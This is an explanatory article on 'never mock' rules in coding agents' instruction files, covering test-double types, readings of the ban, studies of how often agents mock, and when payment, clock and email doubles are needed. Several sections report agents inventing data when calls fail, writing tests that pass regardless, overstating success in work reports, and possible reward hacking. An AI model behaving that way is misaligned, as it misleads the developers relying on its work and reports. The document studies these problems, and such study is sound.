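# Blanket "never mock" rules for coding agents and legitimate test doubles

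## What is a test double, and what does "never mock" forbid?

A test double is code that stands in for a real part of a software system while a test runs. For example, an online shop's tests might replace the card payment service with a few lines of code that always return "payment accepted", so that the tests don't charge anyone's card. Programmers commonly call any test double a mock. Some now give AI coding agents a standing instruction never to use mocks, and what that forbids depends on how the agent interprets "mock".

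### Agents and their instruction files

A coding agent uses a large language model to work on a software project with little supervision. It reads the project's files, changes the code, runs the tests and proposes the result for merging. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) treat Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor as the leading examples.

An instruction file is a text file, usually inside the project, that the agent reads as standing instructions. Its name depends on the product. One widely used format is AGENTS.md, which its website describes as a README for agents (a README is the file that introduces a project to people). Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises developers to add to it when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. The same page warns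 that Claude treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration". No software checks each action against the file, so the scope of a rule depends on how the model interprets it.

These files are common in projects where agents already work. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sampled 1,000 GitHub projects to which agents had submitted changes. They found at least one instruction file in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. The shares among software projects in general are probably lower. Averaged over four file formats, 81% of files had a list of dos and don'ts, the most common type of content, and 59% had a section on running tests.

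### Tests and what they depend on

An automated test is a short program that runs part of a product and compares what happens with what should happen. Martin Fowler's *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) opens with an example in which a warehouse holds 50 units of Talisker whisky. The test creates an order for 50, runs the code that fills the order, and checks that the order is marked as filled and the stock is zero. A second test orders 51 and checks that the stock is unchanged.

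The order is the code under test, the part of the program whose behaviour the test is meant to check. The warehouse is a dependency, a component the order can't work without. The 50 units of whisky are part of the test's fixture, the data or setup prepared for a test. Fixture data is nearly always invented, and people don't consider that dishonest.

Fowler's test uses the real warehouse because it is easy to work with, but other components are not. In another of his examples, the shop should send an email when it cannot fill an order, and testing this with the real mail system would send messages to actual customers. Gerard Meszaros's *Test Double Patterns*, a chapter of the book from which Fowler takes his vocabulary, lists the usual problems: the dependency is unavailable, it will not return the result the test needs, or using it has unwanted side effects. Side effects matter most with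 a live service, a real external system whose calls can cost money, change data or reach people. Test isolation means keeping a test's result independent of such systems and keeping the test harmless to them.

A test double provides that isolation. Meszaros named it after the stunt double in films, who must know how to fall off a building but doesn't need to be able to act. Similarly, a test double must accept the same calls as the real component but needs only the behaviour that the test requires.

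### The five kinds of double

Meszaros distinguishes five, by the job each does in a test.

A *dummy* stands in for a component that the code requires but the test never uses. *The Little Mocker* (Martin, 2014), a dialogue about these terms, describes a system that can't start without a component that checks passwords. The test verifies only that a new system has zero users logged in. Nobody logs in, so the password checker never runs and a dummy is enough. If called, the dummy would return an empty value that would crash any code that tried to use it, which Martin considers an advantage.

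A *stub* returns preset answers. Meszaros's example is a component that displays the time and should show "Midnight" at midnight. A test that used the computer's real clock would fail at almost any other time, even if the component worked, so the test uses a stub clock that always returns 00:00. Another version of the stub raises an error instead of returning a time, so the test can check that the component displays "Invalid Time".

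A *spy* can return answers like a stub, and it also records the calls it receives. In Meszaros's airline example, removing a flight must add an entry to an audit log. A test that checks only whether the flight is gone would not catch a missing entry. So the test replaces the log with a spy, removes the flight, and then checks that the spy recorded exactly one call, with the right action code, date, user and flight number.

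A *mock*, in the strict sense, checks the calls itself. The test sets up the mock in advance with the calls it should receive. If the airline system then tries to log the wrong user, the mock fails the test immediately, and a final check detects any expected calls that were never made.

A *fake* is a working but much simpler implementation of the real component. Meszaros's team replaced a database with in-memory tables, and the tests ran 50 times faster. Such a fake stores and returns records, so the code under test can use it for a long series of operations. Fowler adds that a fake takes some shortcut that makes it unfit for production.

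These categories overlap. *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025) gives an example in which one object, of the kind made with the Java tool Mockito, serves as both a stub and a mock. Fowler's example of a spy is an email service that counts its messages, but a few paragraphs later he writes such a service and calls it a stub.

In everyday speech, people mostly ignore the scheme. According to Martin, "mock" is both slang for the whole family and the formal name of one member. He explains that an early paper defined the mock object, and people who hadn't read the paper picked up the word because it was short and worked as a verb. Specialists were also inconsistent. In *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, Meszaros tabulates how other sources name the things in his scheme, and what he calls a test stub appears as a stub, a fake, a dummy and a mock. The loose sense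 also appears in programming tools. Python's standard kit for making doubles is called `unittest.mock`, so a programmer who wants a plain stub clock will probably type "mock" to get one. Hora and Robbes also use the word loosely when they report that agents add mocks in 36% of the commits (saved sets of changes) in which agents touch tests, against 26% for other commits.

### How much of the system a test runs

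A unit test runs one element of a program, such as the function that adds up a shopping basket. An integration test runs several components together, such as the order code and a real database, to catch faults in how they combine. An end-to-end test follows one complete path from the user's input through every layer to the outcome. For example, a script opens the shop in a browser, buys a bottle and looks for the order in the warehouse system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that end-to-end tests typically need a deployed copy of the system or something close to it, realistic input, and a way to observe effects such as files written or services called.

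Programmers often picture the levels of testing as a pyramid. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which the lower layers have more tests, which run faster, and the upper layers give more confidence. Instruction files can also separate the levels. Anthropic's sample CLAUDE.md for an insurer's customer portal has one command for the unit tests and another for the integration tests, which need Docker, a program that runs other software in self-contained packages.

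Whether a test is a unit test or an integration test doesn't determine whether it uses doubles. Fowler's whisky test is a unit test that uses a real warehouse object. An integration test can replace one slow or complicated component and still be useful, though *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that replacing all of the interacting components gives no real insight into how they fit together.

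### Three readings of the ban

An instruction file that says "never mock" could mean at least three things.

It could mean: put no placeholder output in the product. Placeholder output is invented data or unfinished logic that the product presents as working. Willitzer (2025), in *Claude-Code Development Guidelines*, clearly has something like this in mind, since his "NO MOCKS" heads a ban on mock data, placeholder functions and simulated responses. MuleRun's *Production Code Standards* limits its rule expressly to production code, the code that customers run, and one of the things it forbids comes down to this line:

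```python
def process_payment(amount): return True    # in the shop itself
```

A shop with this line in it would accept every order and collect no money. Martin gives nearly the same line as a good example of a stub: a password checker that always returns `true`, so that tests of pages only logged-in users can see don't have to go through a login that other tests already cover. In the product, that checker would let anybody in. The difference lies in where the line is used and what it is presented as, and the word "mock" alone specifies neither. Willitzer's "Never create mock data" has a similar gap. It doesn't mention tests, so an agent could take it to cover the 50 units of whisky.

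The ban could also mean: never let a double replace the code under test. That would rule out a test such as this one:

```python
with patch("shop.total", return_value=90): assert shop.total(basket) == 90
```

`patch` is Python's tool for temporarily replacing one piece of code with another. The line replaces the shop's price calculation with the answer 90, then checks that the answer is 90. It would still pass if the real calculation charged every customer double. People made this mistake long before coding agents did. Meszaros calls it common among those new to stubs and warns that they end up testing the wrong software.

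Or the ban could mean exactly what it says in the widest sense of the word: no double of any kind, in any test. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant, developed by Koushik Sen, whose built-in instructions take this position without ambiguity. They call for end-to-end tests only and add: "Do not use mocks, patches, fakes, or test doubles." That forbids the following line, from a set of ordinary unit tests in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*:

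```python
with patch("myagent.tools.search_api", side_effect=ConnectionError("API down")):
```

Here the double replaces an online search service and simulates a lost connection. The test then runs the real search tool and checks that it returns a proper error message.

(A pedant with Meszaros's book open could find a fourth reading, on which the rule bans strict mocks and permits stubs and fakes. Given how programmers talk, few can intend it, but the words allow it.)

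A careful programmer loses almost nothing by following the bans on placeholder output and on replacing the code under test. Placeholder output deceives whoever uses or reviews the product. A test that replaces the code it should check is worthless, even if its author meant well, because no fault in that code can make it fail. A developer who finds an agent producing either has good reason to object.

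The total ban removes both of these, as well as the midnight clock, the audit-log spy and the in-memory database, none of which misleads anyone. *KISS Sorcar* argues for the ban on the grounds that doubles hide the real dependencies, so every test can pass while the system as a whole is broken. Meszaros shares the worry, since a test with a double runs the program in a different configuration from the one customers will use, but he asks only for at least one test that runs without the double. Even Fowler's "classical" testers, who prefer real objects wherever they can have them, would use a double for the mail service. Python Basics' *Limitations of mocking*, a tutorial that tells agents to avoid mocking as much as possible, still recommends it for payments and email.

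The total ban is also hard to reconcile with other things developers ask for. The *KISS Sorcar* instructions tell the agent to aim for tests of every branch of new code, and the paper explains that this includes error-handling branches. An agent can trigger some errors for real, for instance by pointing the program at a file that does not exist, but a real outage at a payment company is harder to produce.

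A blanket ban states no scope, exception or reason, so the agent has to choose among these readings. The developer may have wanted only to stop faked results and empty tests, but an agent that applies the ban to every test double also can't use the stand-in for the payment company. It may then leave the payment code untested or test it on the live service.

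## Why do developers ban mocks in coding agents' instructions?

Developers ban mocks because of two bad experiences with agents, and they use the word "mock" for both. An agent that can't get real data may invent some without saying so, and an agent asked for tests may write tests that pass no matter what the program does.

### Invented results

A user of Replit, a service where people build software by instructing an agent, describes the first experience in a forum post titled *How to get replit to stop faking / hallucinating when building?*. When the agent tries to fetch data from an API (an interface for requesting data or actions from another program) and the call fails, "it will just make up fake results instead of telling me". The user minds not being told more than the failure itself, because someone then has to discover that the data is fake and trace its source.

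In another thread on the forum, *Feedback on Claude’s tendency to produce fallback/mock implementations*, users complain about fallbacks, the alternative steps a program takes when the intended one fails. One user saw an agent adding code that would generate a new ID whenever it found no matching record, so the program would never report a missing customer. Another routinely tells the agent not to use mock data or placeholders and still finds them, but thinks the instructions "do help somewhat". A third had seen no effect from saved instructions.

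In *I Built a Social App in a Week with Claude Code*, Meiklejohn (2026) reports buttons that didn't work and pages that called nonexistent parts of the server ("phantom APIs, confidently wired up").

These are anecdotes, but two studies from November 2026 suggest that the problem is common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that agents gave developers about their work with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. Outright invention seems to be less common than exaggeration. The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success, sometimes when the agent had made real changes and checks had passed.

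Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested something closer to the Replit complaint. They gave four agents tasks that required files, databases and a web server, and made one of the agent's calls go wrong. The agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17% of 2,100 such runs. The rate ranged from 6% to 26% across the four agents, which did not include the strongest commercial models.

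Agents gave false answers more often when they couldn't see the failure. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents made up an answer in 15% of runs and admitted the failure in 78%. When a call returned only part of the data, with no error, they gave a false answer in 38% of runs. One agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported $32,000 as the revenue "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

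Kaynar and colleagues then added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. When access to a file was refused, made-up answers fell from 15% to 6%. When the data was partial, the instruction didn't help (38% before, 40% after), because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. So a written rule against faking is sensible to try, at least for failures the agent can see.

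Developers find invented values in finished code, too. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova et al., 2026) lists hard-coded placeholders among 87 kinds of problem that developers attribute to AI-written code. In one case, Copilot moved a project to a newer version of the encryption library OpenSSL and made up the checksum, the value that confirms a download is intact, so the project's script would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it. The paper also lists incorrect or unneeded mocks and stubs.

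### Tests that cannot fail

Invented data in a test is normal, like Fowler's 50 units of whisky. The trouble starts when the test checks the invented data instead of the program. Suppose an agent has to test that signing up saves a new customer:

```python
def test_sign_up_saves_customer():
    db = Mock()
    db.find.return_value = "ana@example.com"
    sign_up(db, "ana@example.com")
    assert db.find("ana@example.com") == "ana@example.com"
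```

`Mock()` creates a double that accepts any call, and the next line sets the value its `find` function returns. The test runs the real `sign_up`, then calls `find` to look up the customer and gets the preset value. If someone deleted everything inside `sign_up`, the test would still pass. With a real database, or even an in-memory fake, the lookup would then find nothing and the test would fail.

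A reviewer can miss this more easily than a test that replaces the code under test, because here that code runs. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, doesn't reveal the problem either, because the test still raises it. drsh4dow, in *No Mocks*, a chapter of the *Agentic Coding Field Manual*, calls the result "coverage theater" and gives the example of a sign-up test that replaces the database, the login system and the email service all at once.

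A sound test that uses a double can also mislead. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool. The plugin was supposed to start without hanging, and the agent tested it with a mock client in place of OpenCode's actual services. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, but it showed only that the plugin could start without those services. The agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried it at once, and it hung.

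Agents get the details of doubles wrong as well. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), Ning, Dong and colleagues removed the doubles from 165 sets of Java and Python tests, had language models and coding agents write new ones, and compared these with human-written reference versions. On the Python tasks, the values returned by agents' stubs had an F1 score of 49 out of 100 for agreement with the reference, against 68 for models working without an agent's tools. F1 penalises both missing and superfluous values. A stub that differs from the reference isn't always wrong. But in Java, the agents' tests ran successfully far more often than the plain models' tests without being consistently more faithful, and extra time slightly increased how often they ran successfully but did not make them more faithful. An agent can keep adjusting a test until it passes without making the double behave more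 like the real component.

### How often agents mock

None of this shows that agents use doubles more than other programmers do. The main evidence on whether they do comes from Hora and Robbes, who examined 1,254,878 commits made in 2025 in 2,168 GitHub repositories. They chose active repositories written mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript that contained a file or folder for Claude, Copilot or Cursor.

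Commits made by coding agents often name the agent as author or co-author. Hora and Robbes searched those fields for agent names and found 48,563 agent commits. They checked 500 by hand, and all were correctly identified. They counted a commit as a test commit if it added or changed a file whose name or folder marked it as a test.

They also relied on names to detect doubles. Their program looked for "mock", "stub", "fake", "spy" or "dummy" within the names in the test code, and for Python's patching tools. It counted any commit that introduced at least one such name. They checked 100 commits by hand and found that the program had classified 94 correctly. That check did not measure how many doubles the program missed, and the program would have missed an in-memory database called `TestStore`.

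| Share of test commits that add a double | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All repositories | 36% (3,934 of 11,035) | 26% (40,966 of 158,326) |
| Repositories created in 2025 | 34% | 29% |
| Median repository with 50 or more agent commits | 36% | 28% |
| Median repository with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |

The first row, which is the one people quote, could mislead. If agents work in projects where everybody mocks a lot, their figure will be high even if they have no such habit of their own. So Hora and Robbes also compared agents with others in the same repository, using only repositories with at least ten test commits. The last two rows give the results, for 179 and 282 repositories respectively.

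Both differences are statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce them. That doesn't make them large. To measure their size, Hora and Robbes used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(agents' share > others' share) − P(agents' share < others' share)

Delta compares the agents' share with the others' share, each drawn at random from the repositories. It is 0 if neither tends to be higher and 1 if the agents' share always is. In the repositories with 50 or more agent commits, delta was 0.252, which counts as a small effect. Ignoring ties, the agents' share would be higher in about 63 of 100 draws. In the repositories with fewer agent commits, delta was 0.002, or practically nothing, but the data there are thin. Agents had made a median of five test commits per repository, so in a typical one a single commit moves their share by 20 percentage points.

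Agents may have written some of the "others'" tests. Hora and Robbes call this group "non-agent", and they established only that no agent had signed its commits. The group therefore includes developers who paste in an agent's code or remove its signature. If that happens often, the true gap between agents and people is probably wider than the measured one. *Over-Mocked Tests and Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) nevertheless calls the group's tests "human-written", and Ning and colleagues also summarise the finding as a comparison with human developers.

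Hora and Robbes write that agents "predominantly use the *mock* type (95%)", while other committers use a wider variety (mock 91%, fake 57%, spy 51%). These percentages are shares of the 496 repositories where an agent had added at least one double, not shares of the doubles themselves, which is why the figures for other committers can add up to 199%. In 95% of those repositories, at least one agent commit contained a double with "mock" in its name. Because doubles are classified by name, a plain stub made with Python's `Mock` counts as a mock. Other committers also had more chances to use each type at least once. In the median repository with 10 to 49 agent commits, agents had made one commit that added a double and other committers had made 12.

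Hora and Robbes counted doubles without judging whether each was appropriate, which is the main limitation of their study. They would count the hollow sign-up test and Meszaros's midnight clock the same way. They suggest that agents may overuse mocks because such tests are easier to generate, and they leave it to future work to determine which mocks were avoidable. As evidence of overuse, they cite an earlier experiment on one software project, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o often proposed more mocks than the developers had used. They also quote the programmer Kent Beck, who complains of a model choosing a mock "even though the actual object is fine".

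Agents' tests are worse than people's in some ways, but not in all. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared Python test files from changes proposed by agents and by people. Strict checks, which test for a specific value or condition, were slightly more common in people's tests (88% against 85%). Agents tried nearly twice the variety of awkward inputs, such as zeros and empty lists. But their tests also had more features that make results vary from one run to the next, mostly because they used real files and unpredictable values. Using more test doubles would reduce that variation.

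The numbers are evidence only that agents add test doubles somewhat more often than others do, mainly in projects where agents do a lot of the work. A developer's reason for banning doubles therefore has to be their effect on tests.

### The published bans

Several developers have published their bans for others to copy, and working projects such as browser-use have similar rules. Eric Florenzano (ericflo, 2025) posted his as *NO MOCKS, NO FALLBACKS, FAIL FAST, FAIL LOUD*, with the note "Written by Claude Opus, endorsed by me". The text gives four reasons against mocks: they create false confidence, diverge from the real system's behaviour, hide problems between components, and make debugging harder.

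False confidence is the most serious of these because it defeats the purpose of testing. A developer with no tests knows that the sign-up page might be broken and tries it before release, but one who sees the hollow test pass skips that check. This matters more with an agent, which can write tests faster than anyone can read them, so the developer has little to go on except whether they pass.

A test double that was accurate at first can become inaccurate when the real service changes. Suppose a shop's tests use a stub that imitates a payment company's replies, which contain a field called `status`. If the company later renames the field `state`, the shop's software can no longer read the real replies, but every test still passes because the stub still sends `status`. Hora and Robbes similarly warn that a test with a mock guarantees success only if the mock matches the real implementation,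 which is hard to ensure as the real code changes.

The OpenCode user ran into hidden problems between components. Such problems also explain why Florenzano bans fallbacks along with mocks, since both let a program carry on when something real is missing. In one example, a program needs Redis, a data store, but Redis isn't running. Florenzano says the program should stop with an error, not quietly use a local copy of the data. Florenzano doesn't elaborate on debugging, but presumably the point is that a programmer who sees a failure must first work out whether the fault is in the program or in the test double.

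drsh4dow adds an argument specific to agents. Models learned from millions of test files full of mocks, so they produce mocks by default, and such tests "always pass, and look productive". The chapter offers no measurements for this. The 36% that Hora and Robbes found is at least compatible with it, though a habit learned from human programmers wouldn't by itself explain why agents mock more than the others.

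The chapter also addresses the objection that some things can't be tested without a mock. "That's a design problem", drsh4dow replies, and the developer should redesign the program. drsh4dow advises running tests on the same database engine that the finished product uses, starting the actual server and sending it requests, and checking emails with "a real SMTP test server, not a mock". (SMTP is the standard protocol for sending mail.) A test server that stands in for the live mail service is arguably a fake in Meszaros's sense, so even this "never" rule uses "mock" in a narrower sense. The line that drsh4dow recommends for AGENTS.md, "Avoid mocks as much as possible", is milder than the chapter's title.

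NessimBenA's *Mitigating Claude Code Reward Hacking issues* is more concerned with data. Its suggested CLAUDE.md includes the rule "Never use mock or fabricated data", because Claude Code would use mock data to make a test pass when the code didn't work with real data. NessimBenA tentatively attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model rewarded during training for passing a check can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. If that is right, agents will tend to write tests in which a mock supplies the expected answer. The rules require the agent to ask for real inputs or credentials when they are missing.

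### An older dispute

Programmers were arguing about mocks long before they used coding agents. *A story about mocks* (apenwarr, 2013), a blog post by Avery Pennarun, now chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, describes how he needed to fix a program's handling of HTTP redirects. In a redirect, a web server tells a program to look elsewhere for what it requested. The existing tests couldn't test redirects because they connected the program to a mock that left out HTTP altogether, so Pennarun replaced the mock with a real client and server.

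At first his new tests passed, although he hadn't fixed the bug. They were using a different HTTP library from the actual program. Once he corrected that, the test froze because of a timing fault in libcurl, a library he hadn't written and didn't want to test. The same fault was probably why the product had been freezing at random on a few devices in the field.

A mock of libcurl would almost certainly not have contained that fault, because people who write mocks put in the behaviour they expect. Pennarun concludes that "other people's code is part of your program, like it or not". He also suggests that programmers use mocks because they want to find bugs in their own code and not spend a day on somebody else's. A mock also gets a coding agent to a passing test sooner.

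Real dependencies didn't solve every problem for him. He fixed the fault by upgrading libcurl and didn't notice that the upgrade broke encrypted connections. He also accepts mocks when there is a good reason for them, such as a library that depends on an outside network.

Borretti's *Test Against Reality* looks at web applications that depend on many outside services. A typical test of such an application intercepts an upload to S3, Amazon's file storage, and returns a preset "success", then intercepts the download and returns preset data. Borretti calls this "completely tautological" because the test compares one of its own preset values with another. The sign-up test above has the same fault, which is easy to see because the test is only five lines long. In Borretti's experience, hundreds of lines of setup hide it. The preset values are also scattered across the tests, so a mistake in them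 can't be corrected in one place.

Borretti prefers to test against a local copy of the real service. If there isn't one, Borretti's second choice is a fake in Meszaros's sense, which Borretti calls a "service stub" or, if it runs as a separate server, a "fake server". So Borretti objects only to test doubles that return preset answers.

### Why make the rule absolute?

Pennarun and Borretti both allow exceptions, as experienced programmers tend to when arguing with other programmers. Developers have decent reasons to drop those exceptions when writing instructions for an agent.

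One reason developers ban mocks outright is that the rule is short. "Never mock" takes two words in a file that also has to hold the project's other rules. Explaining fairly when a test double is acceptable would take a paragraph, and the developer would first have to work out their own view.

An absolute rule is also easy to check. Hora and Robbes's program needed little more than a list of words to find commits that added doubles, and it was right 94 times in 100. A developer could run a similar search over everything an agent proposes, and Florenzano's text tells reviewers to reject any change that introduces a mock. To enforce "mock only where appropriate", somebody has to read each test and understand the dependency it replaces, and many people use an agent to avoid exactly that sort of work. (The search has a loophole, since a double with an innocent name gets through.)

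The strongest reason is that an exception leaves the decision to the agent. Applying one such as "unless the real service is impractical" takes judgement, and the agent has to exercise it in the middle of a task that it can finish sooner with a mock. The developer pedronauck has published testing instructions for agents that list warning signs, including "I'll mock this to be safe" and "This might be slow, better mock it". Both sound reasonable and would fit under a loosely worded exception. A team can give that kind of discretion to a colleague whose judgement it knows, but the people in the Replit threads have seen their agents misuse it. Even if the user's own request conflicts with NessimBenA's rules, the agent must ask for clarification and "default to these rules".

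Agents have also made the ban easier to follow. Mocks appealed to programmers largely because they avoided the tedium of setting up real databases and servers for tests. An agent can do that setup, so Florenzano's text calls for Docker containers and "real databases, real APIs, real services". This is easy for a database, which anyone can run on their own machine, but a developer can't run a private copy of a payment company's service.

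## When does a sound test need a double?

A test needs a double when the real dependency would do damage, cost too much or give varying results, or when the test calls for a failure that nobody can produce at will. Consider a service that renews subscriptions. It depends on a payment company, a database, a clock and an email service, and its main function might look like this:

```python
def renew(sub_id, db, cards, clock, mailer):
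    sub = db.get(sub_id)
    if clock.today() < sub.paid_until:
        return
    key = f"{sub.id}:{sub.paid_until}"
    charge = with_retry(lambda: cards.charge(sub.customer, sub.price, key))
    db.extend(sub_id, next_renewal(sub.paid_until))
    mailer.send(sub.email, receipt(charge))
```

The function takes its four dependencies as arguments, so a test can pass in different ones. When the paid period ends, the function charges the card (retrying if the connection times out), moves the `paid_until` date forward a month and emails a receipt.

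### The four dependencies

The clock should be a stub, like Meszaros's midnight clock, so that a test can set the date to 1 March on any day. *Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly's chapter on testing practice at Google, uses the system clock as an example of nondeterminism, where a test's result can change even though the program hasn't. Little can go wrong with this stub, because the service reads only the date from the clock.

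The email service should be a spy or a strict mock. Nobody can take back an email, so the tests must not send real ones. They need to check that the code calls the service to send exactly one receipt, to the right address and for the right amount. Trenk and Bly generally discourage tests that check calls, because a call doesn't prove that anything happened as a result. They make an exception for calls that change something outside the program, and sending an email is their first example.

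The database should be real. A developer can easily and safely start a copy of the same database engine, fill it with invented customers and delete it afterwards. It also catches mistakes that a stub can't, such as the faulty queries and records that refer to something nonexistent mentioned in Interstellar AI's *Testing*, a set of team conventions from April 2026. The usual reason to replace a database is speed. Trenk and Bly write that an extra second per test may be fine for five tests but not for 500. In borderline cases, they would keep the real thing until it becomes too slow. The next choice is an in-memory fake.

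The payment company needs a double more than any of the others. A live charge takes somebody's money and requires a secret key, which a developer has good reason to keep away from a test machine or a coding agent. According to Stripe's *Testing*, the company's contract with its customers prohibits testing in live mode with real card details. Partly because Stripe limits how many requests a customer can make, its *Automated testing* recommends that automated tests use simulated responses, which a ban on every double would rule out.

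The kind of double depends on the test. A stub, which returns a preset answer, is enough to check what happens when a bank declines a card. Stripe suggests making a payment in its test environment with a card number that always fails, logging the error and copying it into the test, so the preset answer at least comes from the real service. A test that involves several payment requests needs a fake, which can record what it has already charged.

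Programmers also use doubles when the real object is tedious to construct. It may need five other objects, each of which needs more. Trenk and Bly understand the temptation but would rather have the test build the object with the same code the product uses.

### A timeout that must not charge twice

Suppose the service requests a charge and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The payment company may have taken the money, and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains that restoring the connection doesn't reveal whether it did. If the service tries again, it may charge the customer twice, but if it gives up, the customer may have paid without getting the subscription renewed.

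Payment companies solve this with an idempotency key, a label that the service sends with each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company returns the first result instead of charging again. `renew` builds the key from the subscription and its date, so every attempt at the same renewal has the same key, even if the program restarts between attempts.

This is easy to get wrong and hard to check by hand. In *Idempotency Issue Causing Duplicate Payment Attempts Through the Square Payments API Integration*, a developer who had added such keys still saw duplicate payments when the network was slow, but couldn't reproduce them reliably. A fake can lose the reply every time:

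```python
class FakeCards:
    def __init__(self, lose_first_reply=False):
        self.charges = {}                  # idempotency key -> charge
        self.lose_reply = lose_first_reply

    def charge(self, customer, amount, key):
        if key not in self.charges:
            self.charges[key] = Charge(customer, amount)
        if self.lose_reply:
            self.lose_reply = False
            raise Timeout()
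        return self.charges[key]

def test_lost_reply_does_not_charge_twice(db):
    cards = FakeCards(lose_first_reply=True)
    renew("sub-1", db, cards, FixedClock(date(2027, 3, 1)), MailSpy())
    assert len(cards.charges) == 1
    assert db.get("sub-1").paid_until == date(2027, 4, 1)
```

Here `db` is a real database containing one subscription, paid until 1 March. The fake records the charge, then raises the timeout. If `renew` retried with a new key, the fake would hold two charges and the first check would fail. If `renew` did not retry, the date would stay at 1 March and the second check would fail.

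The test is reliable only where `FakeCards` behaves like Stripe. Stripe returns an error if a request reuses a key with a different amount, but `FakeCards` would accept it. Version 1 of Stripe's API also keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which an old key can start a new charge. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying at that point and find out what happened to the original request. `renew` has no such limit, so if it ran again two days later, it could charge the customer twice. Another test could show this by moving the stub clock forward two days and deleting the key from the fake. Without the doubles, that test would take two days and might charge someone real money.

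A looser test can miss much more. Trenk and Bly's example of excessive stubbing is a test named `creditCardIsCharged`, which sets five preset answers and checks only that the program called the `pay` function. The test passes even though the preset answer for `pay` is `false`, which presumably means the payment failed. Their improved version looks up the latest charge on the card and checks that it is $500.

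### Flaky runs and paid calls

Tests that depend on a live service sometimes fail when the program is fine, and with many such tests this happens often. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 tests each make one call to a live service, and that each call has a 0.5% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one test fails is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

About 63% of runs would fail even if the code were correct. An agent that ran these tests 20 times during a task would see about 13 failed runs, and it might start changing correct code to fix them. (Real failures tend to cluster because an outage affects many tests at once, so the share of failed runs would be somewhat lower for the same average failure rate.) The service could fail only once in about 20,000 calls if the share were to drop to 1%. It is easier to have fewer tests call the service. If only ten did,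 about 5% of runs would fail.

Running each failed test a second time would reduce failures to 0.0025% of tests, or about 0.5% of runs, but it also hides real faults that appear only occasionally, such as a double charge on a slow network. Interstellar AI calls automatic retries "an anaesthetic, not a cure". If the test charges a card, the second attempt may charge it again.

The cost of paid calls is a simple product:

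monthly cost = tests × calls per test × price per call × runs per month

A suite of 200 tests that each make one $0.02 call costs $4,000 a month if it runs 1,000 times. Ten live tests that run once on each of 20 working days would cost $4. The price per call is illustrative, but 1,000 runs a month is plausible when agents run the tests after every change.

Products built on AI models have this problem throughout, because their main function is a paid call. Debbie O'Brien, in *How We Test an AI Product Without Burning Credit*, describes tests that complete all five exercises in a course where learners chat with AI characters. In each exercise, the learner asks a guide for help, interviews one or more characters and submits a memo. An AI evaluator then reads the whole conversation and scores it. The product calls a model to choose who answers, to generate each reply and to evaluate the conversation,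 and the evaluator's call is especially large.

O'Brien's team replaced only the model. The tests operate the actual desktop app, save messages through the real chat system and check what appears on the screen. The double replaces the three functions that choose who answers, request the reply and deliver updates to the screen. A script supplies the replies and the evaluator's score.

In an earlier version, one message had no matching script, so the app sent it to the real model. The tests passed and nobody noticed that every run cost money. Now the double returns a harmless "ignore" for any message without a script, and the tests check that the evaluator's call went to the double.

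The scripted replies have to change whenever the course does, and the tests are slower than ordinary unit tests. They also can't check whether the evaluator grades well. A test that waits for a score of 100% on the screen checks only that the app displays the score correctly, because the 100% is preset. The choice of who answers is scripted too, so the tests would miss a fault in it. The team would need separate tests with the real model to check the grading and the choice of who answers, though far fewer of them.

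### When a double is wrong

A double must not replace the behaviour under test. In the timeout test, the double for the payment company is fine, but a double for `with_retry` would remove what the test is supposed to check. An agent could easily make this mistake, because `with_retry` looks like just another dependency of `renew`.

Parts that are fast and safe to run should stay real too. `next_renewal` takes a date and returns the date a month later. It is fast and harmless, and it always gives the same answer for the same input. A stub that returned 1 April would save nothing and could hide a fault, such as turning 31 January into 31 February. Trenk and Bly recommend real objects for simple values such as dates and amounts of money.

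Sometimes a double removes a side effect that the test needs. In an example from *Writing Tests*, third774's testing instructions for agents, a program should reject an item that someone adds twice. If the test replaces the database's save function, the program never stores the first item and can't recognise the second as a duplicate. *Writing Tests* recommends replacing only the slow external call that happens along the way.

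Doubles for internal parts can also make a test fail when the program is correct. Google's guidelines for its AndroidX libraries describe a test that replaces a `Bundle`, a simple container for data, with a mock that handles only one call. A developer then changes the program to check first whether the container holds the item. The change is correct, but the test fails because the mock doesn't handle the extra call. Google reports many such failures when its teams updated to newer versions of the libraries.

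### Between a preset answer and the live service

Every double may differ from the real thing, and the risk grows with each added double, much as it does with flaky calls. If each of three doubles behaves correctly in 95% of the situations that matter, all three do so in only 86%. In *Larger Testing*, another chapter on Google's practice, Graves does the same calculation for two doubles that are each right 10% of the time and finds a 99% chance of a bug. Developers therefore use several arrangements that are more realistic than a preset answer but safer than a live service.

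With Docker, a test can start a real database in a container and discard it at the end. This is the best choice for the renewal service. But the test database has its own settings and perhaps a dozen customers, so the test won't catch a wrong setting in the live system or a query that becomes slow with a million customers. The live settings matter a lot. Graves names configuration changes as the leading cause of Google's major outages.

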